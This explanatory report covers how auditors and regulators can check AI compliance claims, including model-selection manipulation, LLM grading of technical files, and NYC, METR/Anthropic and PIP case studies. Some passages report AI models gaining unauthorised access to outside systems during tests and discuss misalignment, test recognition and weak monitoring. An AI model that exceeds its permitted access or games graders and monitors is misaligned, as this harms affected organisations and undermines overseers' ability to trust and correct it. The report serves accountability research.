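An auditor who has the data and code can retrain the model and see that the result differs from the edited one. Retraining doesn't reveal that a company picked its model from many others, because the picked model comes out the same, and the company doesn't have to mention the models it discarded. The table assumes that penalties deter companies from lying outright, but that companies describe what they did vaguely, for example as "model search".

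Hard manipulation works because a flexible model has enough parameters for a company to change one person's result while the effects cancel out for everyone else. Chou and colleagues proved that this is possible if, roughly, the model has at least as many adjustable parameters as there are people in the data. In four datasets, they could reverse the decision for every person they targeted except one. The model's Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, stayed within 1% of the best ordinary model's. But some of the models were very large for their data, such as the one for Florida defendants, which used 24,000 decision trees for 5,278 people. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that a model's size can reveal the manipulation, so an expert who read an honest description of the architecture might become suspicious.

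Soft manipulation is less powerful but looks like normal work. For each dataset, the researchers trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models, varying the model type, settings and data handling. They kept the models whose Brier score was within 1% of the score of the model a good-faith analyst would have chosen. Then they counted the people for whom at least one of these models gave the opposite decision.

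| Data | People tested | Reversible, Brier score only | Reversible, several metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 9,761 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Home-equity credit (HELOC) | 1,899 | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Florida defendants (COMPAS) | 563 | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| German credit | 200 | 48.5% | 35.0% |

No single model could reverse all these decisions. The percentages are most relevant to disputes, where the lender needs only a model that decides against one person. The two smallest datasets had by far the highest rates, probably because small samples make it hard to tell which model is better. Even with the tolerance cut to 0.1%, 41.5% of the German decisions were reversible, compared with none of the home-equity ones.

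A company can also shift the overall figures that make up much of a technical file. Chou and colleagues estimated how much of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California is due to climate change. The good-faith model gave 32%, but choosing a different model could move the estimate anywhere from −11% to 48%. Requiring models to do well on other metrics too narrowed the range to between 1% and 32%.

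The researchers then reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, in areas from insurance to bail. They used a language model to find the documents and read the results themselves. None of the 54 requires a company to register in advance how it will choose its model. The researchers classify the EU AI Act as guaranteeing documentation, with the model and training data available on request or in some cases. An EU authority that asked for everything it could get might therefore catch hard manipulation, but not soft manipulation. They classify the US rules on credit notices as guaranteeing only documentation, which would not be enough to catch either kind.

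### Would their remedies work?

Chou and colleagues recommend *pre-registration*, in which a company writes down in advance which models it will try and how it will choose among them. Drug trials already use pre-registration, and it would suit one-off analyses such as DNA evidence in court. Chou and colleagues accept that it fits lenders less well, because lenders keep updating their models and sometimes change what the models are meant to predict.

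Lenders also already have their data, so a lender could search for a favourable model in private and then register a plan that leads to it. To prevent this, the plan could require the lender to keep whichever model has the lowest Brier score on applications received after the registration date. The lender would have to wait months or years to learn who repaid.

The researchers recommend keeping dated versions of models in constant use, so that a court or regulator can judge a contested decision by the model that made it. A lender then couldn't respond to a complaint by finding a new model that also denies the loan. It could still choose a favourable model before launch, but it wouldn't know who would complain. Keeping dated versions seems the most practical remedy for a lender, and an auditor needs them anyway to check past notices.

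Requiring good results on several metrics is easy but less effective. The additional metrics in the study measured how well the model ranked people, whether its probabilities were accurate, and whether it treated groups differently. Adding them reduced the share of reversible decisions by between a quarter and two-fifths, so most of the freedom to choose remained.

The file has to give reasons for the main design choices, and an auditor can also check these by looking for equally accurate models. The lender will probably say that it needs postcode for accuracy. An auditor with the data and code can test this by training models without postcode. If one of them is just as accurate and no other input acts as a proxy for postcode, the lender's reason is wrong.

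### How much access does an auditor need?

In 2021, while lobbying the EU on the draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated and argue that black-box access, which allows only such testing, is not enough for a rigorous audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access because queries provide evidence about the actual system. It adds that this access carries fewer risks than stronger forms.

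Google has a point about the postcode claim, because a hundred queries refute it more directly than reading the code would. But an auditor who can only send queries has to know what to look for. Casper and colleagues add that such an auditor can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a rule rejects certain applications before the model sees them, the auditor can't tell whether the rule or the model is responsible. Internal test reports also show what the company has already examined, so the auditor can concentrate on what it missed. Casper and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for claims that something is absent, such as a claim that the model uses no proxy for race.

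Companies object to wider access because it is expensive and could expose trade secrets or lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues say little about cost, except that other industries accept the expense of on-site inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors. Reading the lender's formula would cost almost nothing, but analysing the internal activity of a large language model takes specialists and a lot of computing power. It makes sense to start with queries and pay for deeper access only where an important claim depends on it.

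To protect company secrets, Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their analyses on the company's servers without copying the model. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock version of the model and data, and the company would then run those tests on the real ones. This second option protects the secrets, but the auditor again has to trust that the company used the real system. Casper and colleagues concede that some results could allow an auditor to reconstruct the model's weights. They suggest a process for settling disputes over requests for such results, and describe the design of secure access as an open research problem.

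Leaking a powerful general-purpose model, which thieves could misuse, is more dangerous than leaking a credit model. Auditors could work in a secure room at the company and sign confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors because AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors. Their argument is reasonable for small teams of auditors, but each additional person with access adds some risk.

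They describe white-box access and access to code, data and documents as necessary for rigour but not sufficient. For example, an auditor with all of this access could still miss soft manipulation.

### Recording what nobody could check

Casper and colleagues conclude that readers can't interpret an audit unless they know what access the auditors had and what methods they used. A bare "pass" could mean that the auditor tested every claim, or just read the file and found it convincing. The audit report should therefore give a result for each claim, along with the evidence, the version and the date.

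In the entry on postcode, the auditor would mark the lender's claim as false, because changing the flag on the live system reversed 18 of 100 decisions. In the entry on the reported approval rates, the auditor might write that they reproduced the rates with the lender's data but had no independent data on applicants' race. In the entry on the committee's review of features, the auditor might write that they saw the minutes but couldn't confirm what the committee discussed. If the lender says it chose its model only for accuracy, the auditor should mark the claim as unverified, because the lender registered no plan and kept no record of the models it rejected.

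## How well do language models and online tools judge compliance documents?

Someone has to read the lender's file before anyone can test its claims, and that takes time. In *Simplifying software compliance* (Sovrano, Hine and colleagues, 2025), three legal experts checked two technical files of about 20 pages each against a list of questions. They needed about 90 minutes per file on average. A full assessment takes longer, and *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of up to two and a half days and €7,500 per system. Few lawyers specialise in the AI Act, and authorities, notified bodies and companies all need them. A language model can read a file in seconds, so it could relieve much of this shortage if its judgement were good enough.

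### Comparing language models with lawyers

Hardly any real technical files are public, so Marino and colleagues built their test from invented ones. They used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini to write them in three steps:

1. The model invented AI systems for eight high-risk uses, including credit scoring, hiring and exam monitoring.
2. It read one article of the Act and proposed subtle ways in which each system could breach it.
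3. It wrote an excerpt from a technical file that described what the provider had done, without stating whether this complied.

This produced 120 excerpts, a third of which were meant to show compliance. Each excerpt concerned risk management (Article 9), data (10), record-keeping (12), human oversight (14), or accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15). The test leaves out Article 13, on transparency, so it reveals little about how well models judge claims about explanations.

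Six people with legal training then scored the excerpts, three people per excerpt, from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). The middle of the three scores became the reference. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One excerpt about risk management in credit scoring received a 1 and two 5s.

Ten language models scored the same excerpts with the text of the relevant article in front of them. Marino and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large errors more heavily:

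κ = 1 − (average squared gap between model and experts) / (average squared gap expected by chance).

A value of 1 means identical scores, and 0 means no better than chance. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | κ | Same score as experts | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 58% | 17% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58% | 31% | 11% |
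| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44% | 54% | 2% |

Gemini's scores were within one point of the experts' on all but 7 excerpts, which is impressive given how often the experts disagreed with each other. The weaker models mostly scored excerpts too high, which is the more dangerous mistake in a compliance review. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh reduced how far its scores exceeded the experts' on average from 0.46 points to 0.13, but its average error rose from 0.56 to 0.64 because it became stricter without getting better at telling good excerpts from bad ones.

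### From a good document to a compliant system

The systems in this test are fictional, so the scores measure how well a model reads a document and applies the law to its contents, not how well it judges a real system.

One excerpt described a traffic-safety system whose developer had collected data mainly from wealthy city centres. Poorer and suburban areas had about 35% of the roads but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system underestimated the danger there. The experts gave the excerpt a 2 and two 3s, and Gemini gave it a 3. The experts and Gemini could all detect the problem because the excerpt described it and included the figures, which a real provider might have left out.

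The test doesn't cover lies or missing details in the documentation, because Marino and colleagues told gpt-4.1-mini not to generate breaches of that kind. This was a sensible way to keep the test manageable, but it means a high score is no evidence that a model can spot a false file.

Neither a language model nor a human expert can tell whether a compliance document is true just by reading it. Suppose two lenders submit identical files stating that changing the postcode reverses no more than 1% of decisions, but the statement is true of only one of them. A reviewer who sees only the files has to give both the same grade, and will be wrong about one. Only a test on the system can separate the two lenders.

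Relying on such reviews could also make files less honest. Suppose 80 of 100 lenders comply, 15 don't comply and admit it in their files, and 5 don't comply but hide it. A perfect reader approves 85 files, of which 5 (6%) come from non-compliant lenders. If 10 of the 15 lenders that admit it learn to leave out the admission, the same reader approves 95 files, of which 15 (16%) come from non-compliant lenders. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could manipulate their documentation to get a good assessment from a language model. A model is easier to manipulate than a human reviewer because a developer can run the same model privately and revise the file until it passes.

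### Newer models

The ten models in that comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably perform better. The 2026 results come from related tasks. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and five specialised assistants on 110 questions about the AI Act. GPT-5.5 answered 89% of them fully correctly, whether it searched the web or retrieved excerpts from a document collection.

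The specialised assistants scored between 63% and 90%. Only two consistently scored higher overall than GPT-5.5, largely because their answers were shorter and had fewer unnecessary references. Their answers were about as correct as GPT-5.5's. A company that buys a specialised tool may therefore get more concise answers without getting more accurate ones.

The questions were about the law as of 1 May 2026, before that summer's amendments changed the deadlines. One was about high-risk systems in use before 2 August 2026, a date that no longer matters for them. A tool can therefore score well on this test and still give a provider the wrong deadline.

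Models do much worse on legal research when the grading is stricter. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen models 413 questions about US law and counted an answer only if it met every requirement and its sources passed verification. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on 42.9% of the questions. Neither study asked a model to review a technical file, but a reviewer who gets the law wrong will misjudge even an honest file.

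### Online compliance checkers

Many companies will first encounter automated review through a free online tool. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools, including one from the European Commission. The researchers chose the 12 from 45 tools they had inspected in September 2025. The best-known tool had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

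The researchers checked which of 18 articles of the Act each tool covered. Ten tools covered prohibited practices and the classification of high-risk systems. Far fewer covered Articles 9 to 15, which set out the requirements for high-risk systems.

| Kind of tool | Number | What it works from | Coverage of Articles 9 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire that adapts to the answers | 6 | The user's answers | None |
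| Fixed questionnaire | 2 | The user's answers | One covers all but Article 15, the other none |
| Chatbot | 2 | Conversation, and documents in one case | All, though answers may depend on the wording of the question |
| Technical tool | 2 | Model documentation or benchmark results | One covers all, the other all but Article 12 |

Nine of the 12 tools therefore collect no documentation, and Tao and colleagues found none that checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. The lender could learn from a questionnaire that credit scoring is high-risk and get a list of its duties. That is useful, but the tool would have no information about the postcode unless the lender mentioned it. The two technical tools require better evidence, but they don't work out whether a system is high-risk or prohibited.

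Tao and colleagues ran six invented cases through the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. They don't give a rate of correct answers or of agreement between tools, because they didn't try to establish the legally correct result for every case. They did find clear mistakes. The TÜV Risk Navigator classified any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban covers only certain uses by law enforcement. One chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on GPT-5.

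In another conversation, a chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk after the user objected. The new answer was right, but such a tool might also change a correct answer when a provider objects to it. Tao and colleagues conclude that these tools are suitable only for early orientation, and that relying on them could create a false sense of compliance.

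### When one model writes the file and another grades it

Providers will probably also use language models to write their files. If the reviewer is a language model too, it might give fluent wording too much weight. Virgolin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models acting as judges can favour longer answers and their own answers.

In their study, a professional tone revealed little about whether an answer was right. The weakest assistant got only 63% of its answers fully right, but the judge rated 97% of its answers as professional and clear. Someone grading by tone would barely have noticed a difference between the best assistant and the worst.

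The results from *AIReg-Bench* are more reassuring. Since gpt-4.1-mini wrote all 120 excerpts, the bad ones were presumably about as fluent as the good ones, and the best graders still told them apart. There is also no clear sign that OpenAI's models favoured text from another OpenAI model. GPT-4o and o3 mini gave scores that were too high, but GPT-5 and o3 gave slightly lower scores than the experts on average. However, because one model wrote every excerpt, the test can't show whether a grader would prefer a polished file to a clumsy one with the same facts. An authority could check this by rewriting a file in several styles, keeping the content the same, and seeing whether the grade changes.

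A bigger danger is that the provider improves the file without improving the system. Sovrano and colleagues used material from IBM tutorials to draft technical files for two prototypes, one of which approved credit. About half of the required information was missing. Their tool, DoXpert, reported that the credit file contained no assessment of human oversight. After the researchers added paragraphs describing several layers of oversight, DoXpert accepted the item.

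The credit file grew from 10 pages to 21, and most of the legal experts found that it covered 94% of the checklist. But the paper describes changes only to the document. Sovrano and colleagues were producing examples and did not intend to deceive, but a provider could use the same loop to write a complete account of safeguards it never built.

### Tasks that suit automation

Finding missing items is the most promising task, because the answer is in the file and a person can quickly confirm it. DoXpert searches for the passages most relevant to each question and uses ChatGPT only to paraphrase them. On the incomplete drafts, it correctly judged whether an item was present in 82% to 83% of cases. GPT-4 alone was right in 69% to 71%. GPT-3.5 alone answered yes to almost everything, so it was right only about half the time. These models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

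The completed files were a much weaker test. DoXpert agreed with the majority of experts on 97% of questions about the credit file, but a program that always answered yes would have scored 94%. Tests of review tools should therefore include files with many gaps.

Contradictions are also suitable for automated checking. In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that reads companies' answers to compliance questionnaires and their notes on evidence. It applies fixed rules to clear cases and uses a language model for ambiguous ones. For example, it can flag a company that reports measuring accuracy but adds that it does so only offline, with no monitoring of the live system. It also checks whether the stated period for keeping logs meets the six-month legal minimum, and it made no errors on this check in the test.

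Experts identified 37 problems in questionnaires about nine systems. Based on the precision and recall figures, the tool found 32 of them and raised 8 false alarms, while GPT-4o with a few examples found 24 and raised 29 false alarms. The test covered only 41 questionnaire items, and the researchers had designed their categories partly by checking them against real questionnaires, so the tool might do worse on unfamiliar questionnaires.

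Before the tool reports a problem, a language model checks whether another answer clearly confirms that the safeguard exists, and drops the warning if so. In early tests, this cut false positives from 69% to 12%. But the confirming answer comes from the same company, so an untrue statement in one answer can cancel a justified warning about another. A safer design would keep the warning and show the reviewer both answers.

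There is less evidence that tools can find unsupported claims. The same tool can tell a bare "not applicable" from one with a reason, such as that the system uses no demographic data, but it doesn't check whether the reason is true. A program could also list every figure in a file that isn't linked to a particular test run. This would be useful because *VERA* notes that documents don't have to record which run a value came from. If the file cited no test for the lender's claim about postcode, the claim would appear on the list and the auditor would know to test it first.

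## What has happened when outsiders checked companies' own accounts?

Much of the evidence on catching false claims comes from experiments and invented files, because few real checks leave a public record. Three checks with public records covered hiring tools in New York City, a risk report by the AI company Anthropic, and breast implants that a French company sold across Europe. The implant case is relevant to AI because a notified body certified the implants under the kind of product rules that the EU AI Act later adopted.

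### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must tell candidates about the tool and post a summary of the audit on their websites. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), the summary must include the sources of the data and an impact ratio for each group.

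The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Lafargue and colleagues used it in their tests of manipulated samples. Local Law 144 doesn't require the common minimum of 0.80, or any other, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool unless another anti-discrimination law forbids it.

Like any count of decisions by group, the ratio captures the effect of a proxy even if the auditor doesn't know the proxy exists. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

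The choice of data can also hide a problem. Under the rules for the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may rely on an audit that pools several employers' data if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose ten employers of equal size use the same tool. At nine of them, it selects half of the men and half of the women. At the tenth, which uses different settings, it selects half of the men and a quarter of the women. The pooled ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.475 / 0.5 = 0.95, although the ratio at the tenth employer is 0.5.

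Few employers have posted an audit. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (fewer than 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count by Groves and colleagues, who found 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

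The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human's conclusion. An employer that gives the tool's score no more weight than the interview needs no audit, and an outsider can't see how recruiters weigh the two. Wright and colleagues call these cases "null compliance" because a missing audit is not evidence of a violation.

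Nearly all of the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't cover them. If 40 of 100 employers had ratios below 0.8 and none of those 40 posted an audit, every posted audit would still show ratios of at least 0.8.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how New York City enforces its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the Comptroller as calling enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem among 32 companies. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same number of companies. These were unconfirmed,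 and one company could account for several, but the gap is still too large to dismiss as a difference of opinion.

The Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the department struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations.

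The students and the Comptroller's staff both checked whether employers had met their duties to test and disclose. Neither group ran the hiring tools, so they couldn't have found a biased tool whose employer had posted a reassuring audit.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's safety policy commits it to publishing reports on the risks of its models. One section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic makes eight claims there to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm is low. They include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it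 believes.

In October, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed one section of Anthropic's Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither.

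METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

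The difference in reasons matters because if the risk is low only because the models can't do much harm, it may not stay low when Anthropic builds a more capable one. Good safeguards or successful training would give more lasting reassurance. Someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss that difference.

The withheld examples closely parallel the postcode in the lender's notice. Every sentence in the public report could be true, and readers would still get a more favorable impression of the monitoring than METR did after seeing the examples.

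A reviewer who works only from a company's report also can't find what the company overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident that the company's own search had missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, before METR had read anything, staff assembling transcripts for its outside review came across a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

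METR can also compare a report with its own evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and too coarse to show much about the risk. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in a key field.

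Cotra doubts that this kind of checking counts as verification yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that AI companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or refute. The August report is more structured than most, but her criticism has merit. METR had to judge whether the argument as a whole was convincing, because no single test could refute the claim that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". By comparison, an auditor can use a hundred queries to refute the claim that postcode reverses no more than 1% of decisions.

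### What changed with more access

Anthropic commented on the October review before publication. METR made minor changes in response but kept all of its conclusions. Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reported that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team. The METR staff also got company hardware and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

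In November, METR published two assessments based on extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But it found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold, which is a more specific disagreement than a complaint about weak evidence.

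Readers can check less of the reasoning, though. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that it had relied on redacted material and to describe much of it in general terms, which is valuable because readers at least know that something is missing. But they have to trust METR about evidence they can't see, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

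### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants. EU law required a notified body to assess the implants before PIP could sell them, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* describes a notified body's three tasks: inspecting the manufacturer's quality system, inspecting the design dossier, and continuing to check that the manufacturer followed the quality system. The dossier served much the same purpose as the AI Act's technical file.

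Around 2000, PIP's managers started filling some implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the required medical kind. They kept the purchases out of the company's books and falsified invoices so that PIP seemed to be buying the expected amount of medical gel. TÜV carried out eight assessments at the factory between 1998 and 2008 and approved PIP each time. It announced every visit, never examined an implant and never audited PIP's business records. French authorities received information about possible problems in 2009, and a criminal investigation exposed the fraud the next year. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

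TÜV's checks could have found a bad design or careless procedures, but not that the gel differed from the one in the dossier. The business records might not have exposed the fraud, since PIP had falsified them. Testing the implants would have been more reliable. If one in ten contained industrial gel, a random sample of 29 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But TÜV would have had to take the sample without warning, because otherwise PIP could have chosen which implants to present.

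### What the EU Court decided in Schmitt

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her PIP implants removed after the scandal. PIP was bankrupt, so she sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that stricter inspections would have uncovered the fraud. The first court found that she had not proved that she was harmed or that her implants contained industrial gel. It also found that TÜV had no duty to inspect implants or make unannounced visits. The appeal court held that TÜV had not been acting in patients' interests and owed them no duty of care. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU Court what the Medical Devices Directive required.

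In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2017) held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But they had to act with due diligence and take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The Court also held that notified bodies were involved in order to protect patients, but that national law determines when a careless notified body owes patients damages.

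The duty to act on evidence gives a notified body an incentive not to look for any. If it never opens an implant, it is unlikely to find evidence that the gel is wrong, and without such evidence it has no duty to open one. The rules on AI models have a similar gap, since a notified body can demand the trained model only after other means have proved insufficient.

National courts reached different conclusions about TÜV's liability. Medtech Insight's *European Court Weighs In On TÜV Rheinland PIP Case* (2017) says TÜV had already had "a nightmare time" over the issue. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because TÜV had no grounds for suspicion. In another case in 2020, the same court held that patients can in principle claim damages from a notified body that neglects its duties. In 2021, the Paris court of appeal found that TÜV had been negligent.

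The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which replaced the directive in 2021, also requires notified bodies to visit a manufacturer without warning at least once every five years and, on each visit, to test a sample of devices against the technical documentation. Under the directive, TÜV could have made this check but didn't have to.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

PIP's dossier described an implant that the factory often wasn't making, and a technical file can likewise describe a model that isn't the one in use. PIP also paid TÜV, and TÜV started from PIP's documents. A notified body for AI usually has the same relationship with its client. The AI Act doesn't require a notified body for credit models. Where a notified body does check a system, the Act allows it to retest the system after approval but doesn't require it to, which is roughly the position TÜV was in.

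The comparison fails in other ways, some of which make AI easier to check. PIP mixed good and bad implants at random, so an inspector who tested one learned little about the next. Copies of a software file are identical, so an auditor who confirms that a bank uses the tested version has checked every decision that version makes. But an AI system, unlike an implant, can behave differently during a test.

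Compliance was also easier to define for the implants, because the gel was either the approved kind or it wasn't. People can honestly disagree about whether a model is fair, and a notice can omit the postcode without anyone committing fraud. Catching fraud would therefore solve only part of the problem with AI documentation.

Finally, a patient could have her implants removed and tested, and the first court in Schmitt's case thought this would not have been difficult. A borrower who is refused a loan cannot run the lender's model, so public authorities and other auditors matter more for AI than they did for implants.

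### Access, independence, payment and penalties

| | New York hiring tools | Anthropic's risk report | PIP implants |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker saw | Private auditors: whatever the employer or vendor provided. City: mainly public postings | October: the internal report. November: extensive private data | Design dossier and quality system |
| Who chose the checker | Employer or vendor | Anthropic | PIP |
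| Who paid | Employer or vendor | Mostly METR's donors | PIP |
| Control over what the public learned | Employer decided whether the law applied | October: veto and redaction. November: redaction | PIP knew when inspectors would come |
| Consequences | Penalties from $500 | Possible state penalties, public criticism | Prison for managers, claims against TÜV |

Access limited what each checker could find, however independent the checker was. The student investigators in New York had no ties to the employers but could see only what the employers had posted. METR works much more closely with Anthropic and learned far more, but Anthropic grants this access and can presumably withdraw it. A public authority with a legal right to the data doesn't have to trade independence for access, although the right achieves little if the authority rarely uses it.

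Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and its people are too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the standards that apply to accountants.

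Gyges is right that METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, and a regulator should not treat its reviews as a substitute for enforcement. But these ties didn't stop METR from publishing severe criticism, even when Anthropic could have vetoed it. METR has said it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Outsiders can't tell what would have happened to a harsher review under the October terms. The November terms are better in this respect because METR can at least disclose redactions.

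It matters who pays the checker, because a strict checker may lose its client to a lenient one. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their auditors, with one that assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors rechecked some of the auditors' readings. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new system, they reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

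The experiment changed assignment, payment and rechecking together, so it can't show which change had the most effect. All three could be applied to AI. The EU could assign a notified body to each provider and collect the fee itself, and an authority could repeat a few of the tests. These changes would not have been enough in the PIP case unless TÜV had also tested the implants, because a false dossier can mislead even an independent inspector.

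Penalties also depend on someone looking for violations. In New York, the city found one problem where the Comptroller's staff found 17. If the city usually detects violations at that rate, a $500 penalty for a first violation costs an employer less than $30 on average. PIP's managers went to prison, but by then PIP was bankrupt and couldn't compensate the patients.

A penalty for false statements also does little about omissions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It excuses good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances. METR mainly objected that Anthropic's evidence didn't support enough confidence, which is a much weaker criticism than accusing it of a false statement. An employer that decides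 New York's law doesn't cover its tool may never make a public statement.
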